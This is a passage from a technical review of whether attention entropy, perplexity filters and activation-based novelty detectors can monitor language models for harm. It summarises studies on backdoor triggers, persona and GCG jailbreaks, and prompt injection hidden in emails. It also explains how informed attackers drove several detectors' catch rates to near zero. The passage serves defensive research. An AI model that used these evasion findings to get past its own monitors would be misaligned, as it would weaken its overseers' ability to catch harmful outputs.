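Testing whether attention entropy tracks harm or difficulty requires an experiment that varies them independently. Researchers would write requests in groups of four: harmless and easy, harmless and hard, harmful and easy, and harmful and hard. The requests in each group would share a topic and format, be about the same length, and include the same number of images, if any. For example, a harmless chemistry request could ask how to neutralise a corrosive substance, and its harmful partner could ask how to injure someone with it. To make the hard versions, researchers would leave the same kind of clue out of both requests.

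The researchers would also have to measure how hard each request is. They could count how often the model succeeds on harmless requests, but refusals would hide its ability on harmful ones, so for those they would need a version of the same model without safety training.

They would then sample several answers to each request and label two things separately: whether the answer gives substantive harmful help, and whether the model worked out the task. Two comparisons would matter most, each made separately for easy and hard requests:

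- harmful compliance against successful answers to the matching harmless requests;
- harmful compliance against refusals and evasions of the same harmful requests, using only cases where the model worked out the task.

If entropy reflects only difficulty and task success, its AUROC should be close to 0.5 in both comparisons. If the AUROC is well above 0.5 in the first comparison, entropy carries information about harm that a monitor could use in ordinary traffic. An AUROC above 0.5 only in the second would suggest that entropy distinguishes helping from declining, whether or not the help is harmful. With 200 answers in each group, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.03, so even an AUROC as low as 0.60 would be detectable.

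Compliant responses to easy harmful requests would be the hardest to collect, because safety-trained models refuse most such requests. A jailbreak would produce more compliance, but the harmless requests would then need the same jailbreak wrapper.

No published study seems to cross harm with difficulty in this way. Shang and colleagues come closest on difficulty, matching length, format and subject, but they used no harmful requests. Nikolenko and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones on similar topics, but they did not match difficulty, and their models generated no answers to label.

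## Lessons from out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. Long before anyone monitored language models for harm, researchers tried to do this with uncertainty and similar statistics, often in image models. They ran into several of the problems that have since appeared with entropy in language models, and later research explains why some of these are hard to fix.

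### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier gives a probability to each class it knows, such as cat or truck. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the highest of these probabilities as the classifier's confidence and treated low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the name of the field. These are some of their results:

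| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | Photos of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 0.96 | 86% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.85 | 92% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
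| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 0.61 | 93% |

Entropy would have given much the same results as confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the predicted probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals log K minus the entropy for K classes. Its AUROCs were close to those for confidence.

The method worked on many of these pairs because the familiar inputs were easy to classify. The digit classifier was presumably almost certain about most test images, since it misclassified only 1.7% of them. Its average confidence on random noise was 91%, which was still low enough to rank most noise images below most digits. Blog posts were much harder to detect because they resemble newspaper text.

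The same score also detected the classifiers' mistakes on familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Low confidence could therefore mean that an image was unfamiliar or just hard to classify.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

A generative model seems better suited to detecting out-of-distribution images than a classifier, because it learns the distribution of the images and can calculate how likely each one is, while a classifier only learns to tell its classes apart. Researchers usually report this likelihood in bits per dimension, the average of −log₂ p over every colour value in the image. Lower values mean a more likely image, and the measure is the image counterpart of the logarithm of perplexity.

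Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images, with averages of 2.389 and 3.464 bits per dimension respectively (lower means more likely). Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

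Two other kinds of generative model made the same error, and averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers, so the effect was not symmetric.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the data. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. If a model has learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its log density at x is −x²/2 − 0.92, which averages −1.42 over data from that distribution. Data with the same mean and half the standard deviation average −1.04, because more of them lie near the peak. In line with this explanation, fading images towards grey raised their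 likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether likelihoods fell within the usual range for familiar data, treating unusually high values as suspicious as well as low ones. This method detected the out-of-distribution images in several of the difficult cases.

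### Input complexity

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) point out that the typicality test works only on batches of similar inputs. They trace much of the problem with likelihood-based detection to the simplicity of the images and propose a correction that works on single inputs.

They measured each image's complexity by compressing it without loss, as PNG does, and counting the bits. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9 across all their datasets. They also simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood kept rising until only one flat colour remained. File size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the generative models did.

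Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the model's own bit count:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per dimension. A higher score means a less familiar image. The compressor serves as a general model of all images, so S is low when the trained model predicts an image much better than a general model would. For example, suppose a familiar photo takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.9. The house number is more likely under the model, but its score of −0.5 is higher than the photo's −1.0, so it correctly counts as less familiar.

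The table shows AUROCs for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Photos of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 |

The correction for image complexity worked best when the unfamiliar images were much simpler than the familiar ones. It helped less with CIFAR-100, whose photos look similar to the familiar ones but show different kinds of objects. With a different generative model, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 0.535. The correction left little signal when the images differed mainly in content.

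Diffusion models, a newer type of image model, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects their likelihoods, and it also uses a corrected ratio.

A text monitor needs the same kind of comparison, with compressed size as well as prompt length.

### A mismatch between the score and the question

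Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures stem from a more basic problem than the choice of score, which the work on likelihood and complexity tried to improve. A classifier's uncertainty reflects which of its known classes best fits an image, not whether the image comes from another distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

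Detectors can reject familiar inputs and accept unfamiliar ones. Classifiers were uncertain about ordinary photos that show several objects, and uncertainty separated these photos from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The same kind of threshold did worse in a test with text, where a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90% of examples from two other datasets.

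Other detectors measure how far an input's hidden state lies from those of familiar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used such a distance to detect dogs as unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

Irrelevant features can obscure the relevant ones a network has learned. On larger image models, choosing the most useful directions in the hidden states raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

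A perfect generative model would not solve the problem either. In an example from the paper, familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. When one value is drawn at random from each, a perfect model of the familiar values gives the unfamiliar value the lower likelihood 86% of the time. A badly wrong model centred far to the left does so 92% of the time, because its likelihood falls as the values rise. The best score depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which no one can learn from familiar data alone.

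The most direct remedy they consider is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". In their tests, this worked only when the unfamiliar examples used in training resembled those that came later. They also warn that flagging unfamiliar inputs is often the wrong goal, since users usually want a model to handle a noisy photo or a new accent.

### Unfamiliar and harmful

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a harm detector, as these four kinds of request show:

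| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | "Correct the spelling in this letter" | A plainly worded request for help with a threatening letter |
| Unfamiliar | A request for a summary written in a cipher | The threatening-letter request followed by a computer-optimised string of symbols |

A novelty detector should flag the unfamiliar requests in the bottom row, and a harm monitor should flag the harmful requests in the right-hand column, so they agree on only two of the four cells. Perplexity filters have this limitation. A monitor based on the sparser hidden states that Jin and colleagues found for unfamiliar inputs would have it too. A novelty detector is a good substitute for a harm monitor only if most harmful requests look unfamiliar and most unfamiliar requests are harmful.

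### Measuring distance from normal activations

Some recent monitors apply novelty detection to a language model's activations. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, track how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. Their method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), needs 200 ordinary prompts for calibration and no examples of attacks. For each new prompt it works as follows:

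1. Before the answer starts, LCF takes the hidden state h of the prompt's last token at each layer and subtracts neighbouring layers: δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ. In Llama 3 8B, each δₗ is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. It compares each of these numbers with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the 200 ordinary prompts and combines them into one distance per layer: sₗ = √Σ((δ − μ)/σ)².
3. It turns each layer's distance into a z-score, zₗ, which is the number of standard deviations above or below that layer's average distance in the ordinary prompts.
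4. It combines the z-scores of all layers into one number, D = √((z − z̄)ᵀP(z − z̄)), where z̄ is the average over the ordinary prompts and P is the inverse of the layers' covariance matrix.
5. If D exceeds a threshold, the system returns a fixed safe message in place of an answer.

Steps 2 and 4 use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average in units of normal variation. Suppose one number has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a prompt shifts the first by 5 and the second by 0.5, the first has moved 0.5 standard deviations and the second has moved 5. The second therefore contributes nearly all of the distance, even though it changed less.

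Step 2 treats each number separately, while step 4 also accounts for correlations between layers. If two layers have a correlation of 0.9 and both have a z-score of 2, D is 2.1, because these layers usually rise together. If one has a z-score of 2 and the other −2, D is 8.9. Since 200 prompts give a noisy estimate of the correlations among up to 48 layers, LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

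LCF sets its threshold by scoring each of 200 ordinary prompts with a covariance matrix estimated from the other 199, then picking the value that 10% of these scores exceed. The actual false-positive rates were higher, between 12% and 22% in most tests. The method adds less than 0.1% to the running time, but it stops before the first token of the answer, so it cannot detect whether the model complies.

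### Backdoors

LCF did best against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that a trigger in the prompt sets off. A person who downloads a fine-tuned model can easily collect normal prompts but has no examples of the trigger, so a method calibrated only on normal data suits the problem. Min and colleagues tested 56 combinations of four models, seven kinds of trigger and two behaviours:

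| Model | Triggered prompts not flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 12.5% |

The last two rows each leave out one backdoored model on which LCF missed about 77% of the triggered prompts. Min and colleagues excluded these models because they also misbehaved on ordinary prompts. Including them raises the averages to 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% for Llama 3.

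The study also compared 16 signals on Llama 3, including attention entropy. Changes between layers best separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones, with an average gap of 2.2 standard deviations. This gap corresponds to an AUROC of 0.94 if both groups are normally distributed with equal variance.

The backdoors made the models insult the user or refuse harmless requests, so the results are weak evidence about harmful compliance. An attacker who knows about LCF can also train a backdoor to keep D low. Under the strongest version of this attack, LCF missed 4% to 77% of triggered prompts on Llama 3, depending on the trigger. A variant of LCF that monitored only one layer missed at least 90%.

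### Jailbreaks and plain harmful requests

Min and colleagues then applied LCF to the original models, without backdoors. They tested persona jailbreaks that tell the model to ignore its rules, softer role-play, GCG suffixes, and harmful requests with no jailbreak. The table shows the share of prompts that LCF flagged:

| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
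| Persona jailbreak | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG suffix | 66% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Soft role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Plain harmful request | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Ordinary instruction | 13% | 17% | 17% | 22% |

On Llama 3, LCF flagged plain harmful requests only about twice as often as ordinary instructions. A detector trained on labelled attacks separated the same requests from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all four models, so the hidden states evidently contain more information than LCF extracts.

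Qwen2.5-14B's 92% is much better, and Min and colleagues suggest that larger models represent harmful content more distinctly. But the benign examples were general instructions. The harmless prompts in JailbreakBench would have been a harder test, since they made Nikolenko and colleagues' entropy trend fall below chance. The study also did not put harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers.

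A test on prompt injection comes closer to separating novelty from harm. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document the model has to process. The test used 100 emails and 100 programming questions, each in three versions: unchanged, with a harmless extra instruction such as replying in a cipher, and with malicious code. LCF flagged every harmless instruction on all four models. It also flagged all the malicious code in emails, where code looks out of place. In programming questions, it flagged 43% of the malicious code on Llama 3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

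In one programming example on Llama 3, the alarm threshold was 5.57. The unchanged question scored 4.24, and the version with a cipher instruction scored 16.47. The version with code for remotely controlling the user's computer scored 3.65, lower than the unchanged question. The scores in this example reflect how unusual the text is rather than how dangerous it is, although a provider may well want an alarm for any hidden instruction, even a harmless one.

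Length does not seem to explain why LCF detects hidden instructions, since longer instructions tended to raise the score less. LCF does depend heavily on its calibration prompts. General instructions did not work as a baseline for emails or programming questions, so LCF needed separate calibration for each kind of text. A provider with many kinds of traffic would need a baseline for each and would have to update them as users' requests change.

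LCF also could not predict wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models. This suggests that its alarms do not simply flag the model's wrong answers, which is an advantage over entropy for a harm monitor.

### Several novelty detectors at once

*SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) combines several detectors and raises an alarm if any of them does. One measures Mahalanobis distance. The others compress and reconstruct the activations, using principal component analysis (a linear method) or neural networks called autoencoders, and treat a poor reconstruction as abnormal. *SafetyNet* trains all the detectors only on normal behaviour and applies them separately to attention patterns and to the last token's activations.

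The tests used backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in which a trigger word sets off harmful output. For Llama 2, the normal data included general helpful conversations and prompts like those in the attacks, but without the trigger. These prompts are a better control than unrelated text, but they also meant that the detectors only had to pick up the effect of the trigger. The detectors might miss harmful answers that the model gives without a trigger.

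Chaudhary and Barez report 96% accuracy, but they define accuracy as the share of harmful cases caught, so a detector that flags everything would score 100%. The AUROCs are much lower and make it possible to estimate the false alarms. For a yes-or-no decision, AUROC equals the average of the true-positive rate and the share of benign cases left unflagged. The published figures seem to follow this formula. On Llama 3, the Mahalanobis detector for the last token's activations caught 100% of the harmful cases and left 79% of the normal ones unflagged, which averages 0.895, and its reported AUROC is 0.89. Applying the formula to the combined detectors gives the last column:

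| Combined detector | Harmful cases caught | AUROC | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, attention | 97% | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama 2, last token | 100% | 0.87 | 26% |
| Llama 3, attention | 100% | 0.71 | 58% |
| Llama 3, last token | 100% | 0.66 | 68% |

Letting any single detector raise the alarm naturally leads to high false-positive rates. Four independent detectors that each flag 10% of normal prompts would together flag 34% of them.

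Chaudhary and Barez combined the detectors because a model might hide the backdoor from a single one. They simulated this by fine-tuning the models to make their attention patterns or activations look alike with and without the trigger. On Llama 3, one autoencoder on the last token's activations went from catching 92% of harmful cases to 17%, while the linear detector for attention improved from 19% to 96%. The combined detectors still caught at least 96% in the main experiments, but the attention version caught only 78% in an additional test on Llama 2.

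## Perplexity filters and detectors under attack

Researchers have tested perplexity filters for longer than most other safety monitors that use a single number. These filters flag prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold, so they can detect unusual input but not harmful compliance.

### Filters for unreadable text

The perplexity filter dates from 2023, soon after the GCG attack, whose suffixes were mostly unreadable strings of word fragments and symbols. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small older language model, to score 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Most well-formed English scored much lower, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially very short ones and those containing code, mathematics, misspellings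 or other languages.

A plain threshold would therefore cause many false alarms, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length together. Length helps because the attacks are long, while many ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity are only a few words long. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had about the same perplexity as ordinary text.

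*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested perplexity filters on five models with about 7 billion parameters. At most 1% of GCG prompts got through. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so the filter passed every harmful request in that collection when it had no GCG suffix. Only 4% of the attacks worked on ChatGLM-6B, so nearly all the attacks flagged there would have failed anyway.

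They also tried a windowed version, which computes perplexity for each stretch of ten tokens and raises an alarm if any stretch scores too high. Suppose ordinary text has an average negative log-probability of 3 per token, and a 20-token string has an average of 8. If the string follows 15 ordinary tokens, the whole prompt has a perplexity of 350. If it follows 500 ordinary tokens, the perplexity is 24, close to the 20 of ordinary text alone. A window inside the string has a perplexity of 2,981 in both cases.

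The windowed filter flagged 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 16% on one model, while the whole-prompt filter flagged 6% on average. Jain and colleagues write that rejecting one in ten harmless queries would be untenable. They suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

The team also tested attackers who knew about the filter. Their attacks could get past the whole-prompt version almost every time, but only about 20% got past the windowed one, and at that point the attack worked no better than the bare request. Jain and colleagues attributed this to weak existing methods for optimising text and left open whether better methods would change the result. Better methods have changed it at least for the whole-prompt filter, since fluent attacks can now match the perplexity of ordinary prompts, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues note.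 They add that a high score in a single window does not by itself identify an attack.

### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its models against instructions hidden in emails and calendar entries. In a typical case, the user asks for a summary of an email that contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The user's request is harmless, so this is not a jailbreak, but a perplexity filter has to detect the attack text in both cases.

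The filter caught 75% of unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary emails. It caught none of the readable attacks, which came from two methods. The sample may have been small, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false alarms, so there may be no threshold that suits every topic. They do expect the filter to add almost no computation.

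The results on Gemini 2.0 were worse. Despite the filter, the best single text from each of three attack methods succeeded in 65%, 98% and 99.8% of test cases. The 98% came from the method that produces unreadable text. A filter that catches three quarters of attack texts offers little protection if an attacker can find one that passes and send it to many people.

All of those texts came from attackers who did not account for the filter. When attackers accounted for it, the success rate rose to 75% for one method but fell to 68% and 62% for the other two. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can make the search for attacks harder without making the model much safer. The attacks found without the defence still worked, and a real attacker could use those.

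They also tested Attention Tracker, a monitor that looks for signs that injected instructions have diverted the model's attention. They ran it on Gemma 2 9B because testing it on Gemini would have cost too much. At a 10% false-positive rate, it caught 87% of unreadable attacks and 69% of readable ones. Unlike the perplexity filter, it could detect readable attacks, but it raised ten times as many false alarms.

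ShieldGemma, a language model trained to classify harmful content, did better in the same comparison and raised no false alarms. But in the Gemini 1.5 tests, a classifier that mostly used ShieldGemma flagged 31% of harmless cases on Pro and 82% on Flash. The harmless emails in those tests were spam, which probably resembles the content ShieldGemma learned to flag.

### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

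The clearest failure of perplexity filtering appears in *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six jailbreak defences on open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. These models are larger and newer than those in most studies of activation statistics. The 100 jailbreak prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. They use personas, stories and hypothetical scenarios in fluent language. Llama Guard judged whether each answer complied, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

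The perplexity detector never fired in 3,000 records, which combine the same 100 prompts with six models and five thresholds. The jailbreak succeeded in 346 of those records, though many of these repeat the same prompt on another model or at another threshold. Granite 4.1 accounted for 260 of the successes, and two models refused every time.

Pratap and colleagues write that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records without any score above the threshold, but they don't explain how. The heuristic may be why Phi-4 complied with 24% of the jailbreaks without a defence but 11% with the filter, since a detector that flagged nothing could not have caused that drop.

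They conclude that no threshold could restore detection without discarding most harmless traffic, because the attacks score at or below the usual range for harmless prompts. This is plausible and fits what Alon and Kamfonas found for human-written jailbreaks. However, the audit did not measure how many harmless prompts the filter would flag at lower thresholds.

### Four detectors and an informed attacker

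Detectors that read hidden states or gradients have much more information than a perplexity filter, but this did not protect four of them from attackers who knew how they worked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts. They then tested it against a version of GCG adapted to that detector. The last row of the table is their own method, MTK. The percentages are shares of attacks caught:

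| Detector | What it reads | Ordinary GCG, Llama 2 7B | Adapted attack, Llama 2 7B | Adapted attack, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity of hidden states to a "refusal" direction | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | Whether a hidden state lies within learned limits | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | Last-layer hidden states, using a small trained classifier | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | Gradients, which show how training would change the model | 71% | 12% | 0% |
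| MTK | Which stored prompts are nearest at each layer | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The adapted attacks also still worked as jailbreaks. Without any detection, they would have succeeded between 57% and 92% of the time.

MTK, the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues also tested, stores the hidden states of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it ranks the stored prompts by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten closest stored prompts are all harmless, and at least 45.5 if 40 malicious prompts are closer than any harmless one. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts then checks the sequence of these averages across layers. Zhang and colleagues found that harmless prompts stay near other harmless prompts throughout the network, while jailbreaks move between the two groups.

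An 85% detection rate under an informed attack is far better than zero. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 13% of the attacks on Vicuna and 17% of those on Llama 2 would both succeed and escape MTK, compared with averages of 88% and 60% for the other four detectors. They multiply the attacks' success rate by their evasion rate, which assumes that success and evasion are independent.

MTK's advantage may be partly due to a weaker test. Its score depends on positions in a sorted list, which change in jumps, so the attack had to target approximations of the score. Zhang and colleagues tried 27 versions of the attack on Llama 2, and they estimate that at most 19% of attempts in any version both evaded detection and succeeded. This isn't conclusive, because Google's results show that a search for attacks can fail when the defence makes searching difficult, even if many attacks exist. Zhang and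 colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may break MTK.

Detection rates also depend on how many false positives the threshold allows. In a separate test against ordinary GCG attacks, MTK caught 93% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, 74% at 1%, and only 19% at 0.1%. HiddenDetect's detection rate fell from 83% to 3% over the same range. In Tehabsim and colleagues' test on prompts from real users, MTK's false-positive rate also exceeded its target.

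Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B are small models from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. The basic weakness probably does, because an attacker can study a fixed score on newer models too. TERM, which relies on an averaged attention entropy, has not yet been tested in this way.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A monitor can also wrongly flag harmless questions because they contain words such as "bomb" or "criminal". Zhang and colleagues give the example "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" They tested harmless prompts of this kind from OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, using the same thresholds that flagged about 5% of ordinary prompts. They then retrained the other detectors with such prompts labelled as harmless.

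The comparison includes three more detectors. GradCuff also uses gradients, SelfDefend uses a second language model, and SmoothLLM checks whether the answer changes after small changes to the prompt.

| Detector | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | After retraining | Attacks caught | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 55% | 26% | 99% | 99% |
| HSF | 32% | 27% | 38% | 23% |
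| GradCuff | 12% | 8% | 90% | 85% |
| GradSafe | 9% | 8% | 71% | 67% |
| HiddenDetect | 6% | 4% | 83% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 2% | 95% | 81% |
| SaP | 3% | 1% | 73% | 41% |
| MTK | 2% | – | 95% | – |

The effect varied widely. SelfDefend and HSF flagged many more of these prompts than ordinary ones, and GradCuff and GradSafe flagged about twice as many. HiddenDetect flagged about as many, while SmoothLLM and SaP flagged slightly fewer. The four detectors that failed against informed attackers therefore do not all overflag these prompts.

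Retraining reduced these false alarms for every detector, but most then caught fewer attacks. SaP's detection rate fell the most, from 73% to 41%. MTK had a false alarm rate of 2%, but a quarter of its stored harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, the same benchmark as the test prompts, so it is fairer to compare MTK with the retrained detectors. After retraining, SaP and SmoothLLM had as few false alarms as MTK but caught fewer attacks.

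A perplexity filter is unlikely to flag the Harry Potter question, which is in plain English. Its false alarms would instead affect people such as programmers, mathematicians and those who write in less common languages.

### Why one average is a weak barrier

Even when a prompt has 200 tokens, a perplexity filter limits only their average log-probability. A huge number of prompts meet this condition, and harmful requests need not have high perplexity. The fluent jailbreaks in the audit passed, although their writers were presumably not trying to evade the filter. If the formula and threshold are public, an attacker can also check a prompt's score before sending it.

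Keeping the monitor secret removes that last advantage, but this helps only against attacks that need to be tailored to the monitor. The audit's prompts and Google's most successful attacks on Gemini 2.0 passed the perplexity filter without being designed to. Jain and colleagues argue that attackers often don't know the details of a commercial system, so a defence can be useful even if it would fail against someone who knew everything. But they also point out that researchers have broken detectors for manipulated images even when the detector's parameters were secret.

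A richer signal puts more conditions on the attacker. The running total of entropy deviations that Alshaalan and Rodrigues keep, for example, follows a rule called CUSUM:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ),

where ℓₜ is the evidence at step t, positive if it suggests an attack and negative if it does not. One jump of 3 followed by three steps of −1 brings G back to zero, while twelve steps of 0.5 raise it to 6. A brief oddity, such as a rare name, therefore matters less than a lasting change.

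This only works if the underlying score responds to the attack. Pratap and colleagues used the same rule to add up harmfulness scores across conversation turns, in a test where attackers spread a request over four harmless-looking turns. The monitor caught 12% of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of the other conversations, so it raised alarms slightly more often when no jailbreak had succeeded. The work that proposed this kind of monitor had reported a 93% success rate on its own benchmark, but Pratap and colleagues had to choose the accumulation rule themselves.

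Checking more conditions doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. SaP checks several limits at once, and the adapted attacks still reduced its detection rate to zero. Zhang and colleagues explain that hidden states have so many dimensions that an attacker can satisfy every limit and still have plenty of freedom. Jain and colleagues cite theoretical work implying that a strong detector should be as hard to build as a model that resists the attacks.

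Combining detectors means trading missed attacks against false alarms. If any one detector can raise the alarm, an attacker has to evade them all, but users get the false alarms of each. Requiring all of them to flag a prompt reduces false alarms, but lets an attacker succeed by evading just one. A perplexity filter and a detector that reacts to alarming words would probably make different mistakes, so letting either raise the alarm would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless users. A fluent jailbreak that avoids alarming words could still get past both.

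Google's results show that combining defenses can greatly reduce successful attacks without eliminating them. Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injected instructions, still followed them in 94.6% of cases under the strongest attack. Adding a written warning to the prompt reduced this to 6.2%. With the same warning, Gemini 2.0, which lacked this training, followed them in 10.8% of cases.

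The most reliable detector in Google's tests compared the model's planned action with the user's request, without examining the attack text. Even informed attackers succeeded against it at most 3% of the time. This comparison is possible because the attacker controls the email but not the request. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the request too, so a monitor has no equally trustworthy text to compare with the model's behaviour.

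A weak filter can still help a provider that tracks alarms over time. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of evading the filter, an attacker triggers 19 alarms on average before the first success, which may be enough to identify the account. Tracking alarms doesn't help against fluent prompts that the filter never flags.

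## Probes trained on the same activations

A probe uses the same activations as a fixed statistic and needs almost as little computation, but it must be trained on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Probes have come closer to everyday use than entropy monitors. Anthropic has tested one on live traffic, and Google has put probes into Gemini.

### Why direction matters

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

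score = w·h + b.

The two-number hidden states (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Dividing each squared number by the sum of the squares gives shares of 0.36 and 0.64 for both states, so the entropy of the shares is 0.653 for both. But a probe with weights w = (1, −1) and bias b = 0 scores the first state −1 and the second 1. The states lie on opposite sides of the probe's boundary, the line where the two numbers are equal, and only the second counts as harmful because its score is positive.

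Length, entropy and sparsity don't depend on the order of the numbers, so they can't separate these two states. The probe can because training sets w, but this also makes it depend on the training examples. If the harmful examples had a larger first number only because they were phrased as questions, the probe would detect questions rather than harm.

### A statistic and a trained monitor on the same data

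Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, compared a simple statistic with trained monitors, though on sycophancy rather than harm. Four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at one of two answers. When a model gave the hinted answer, the monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

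The statistic was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. If the model always gives its more likely answer, this difference ranks cases exactly as predictive entropy over the two answers would. The entropy is 0.67 when the hinted answer has a probability of 0.6, and 0.33 when that probability is 0.9.

The statistic had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, against 0.96 to 0.98 for the trained monitors. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on questions where rewording changed whether the hint mattered than on the rest. The trained monitors also did worse on those questions but still outperformed it, often by a wide margin. The task probably favours entropy, because a hint most easily changes a model's answer when the model's uncertainty is high, whereas a model can give harmful help with low uncertainty.

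Park and colleagues compared successful and failed jailbreaks, a test that comes closer to detecting harmful compliance. A trained classifier also did somewhat better there than the fixed logit statistic.

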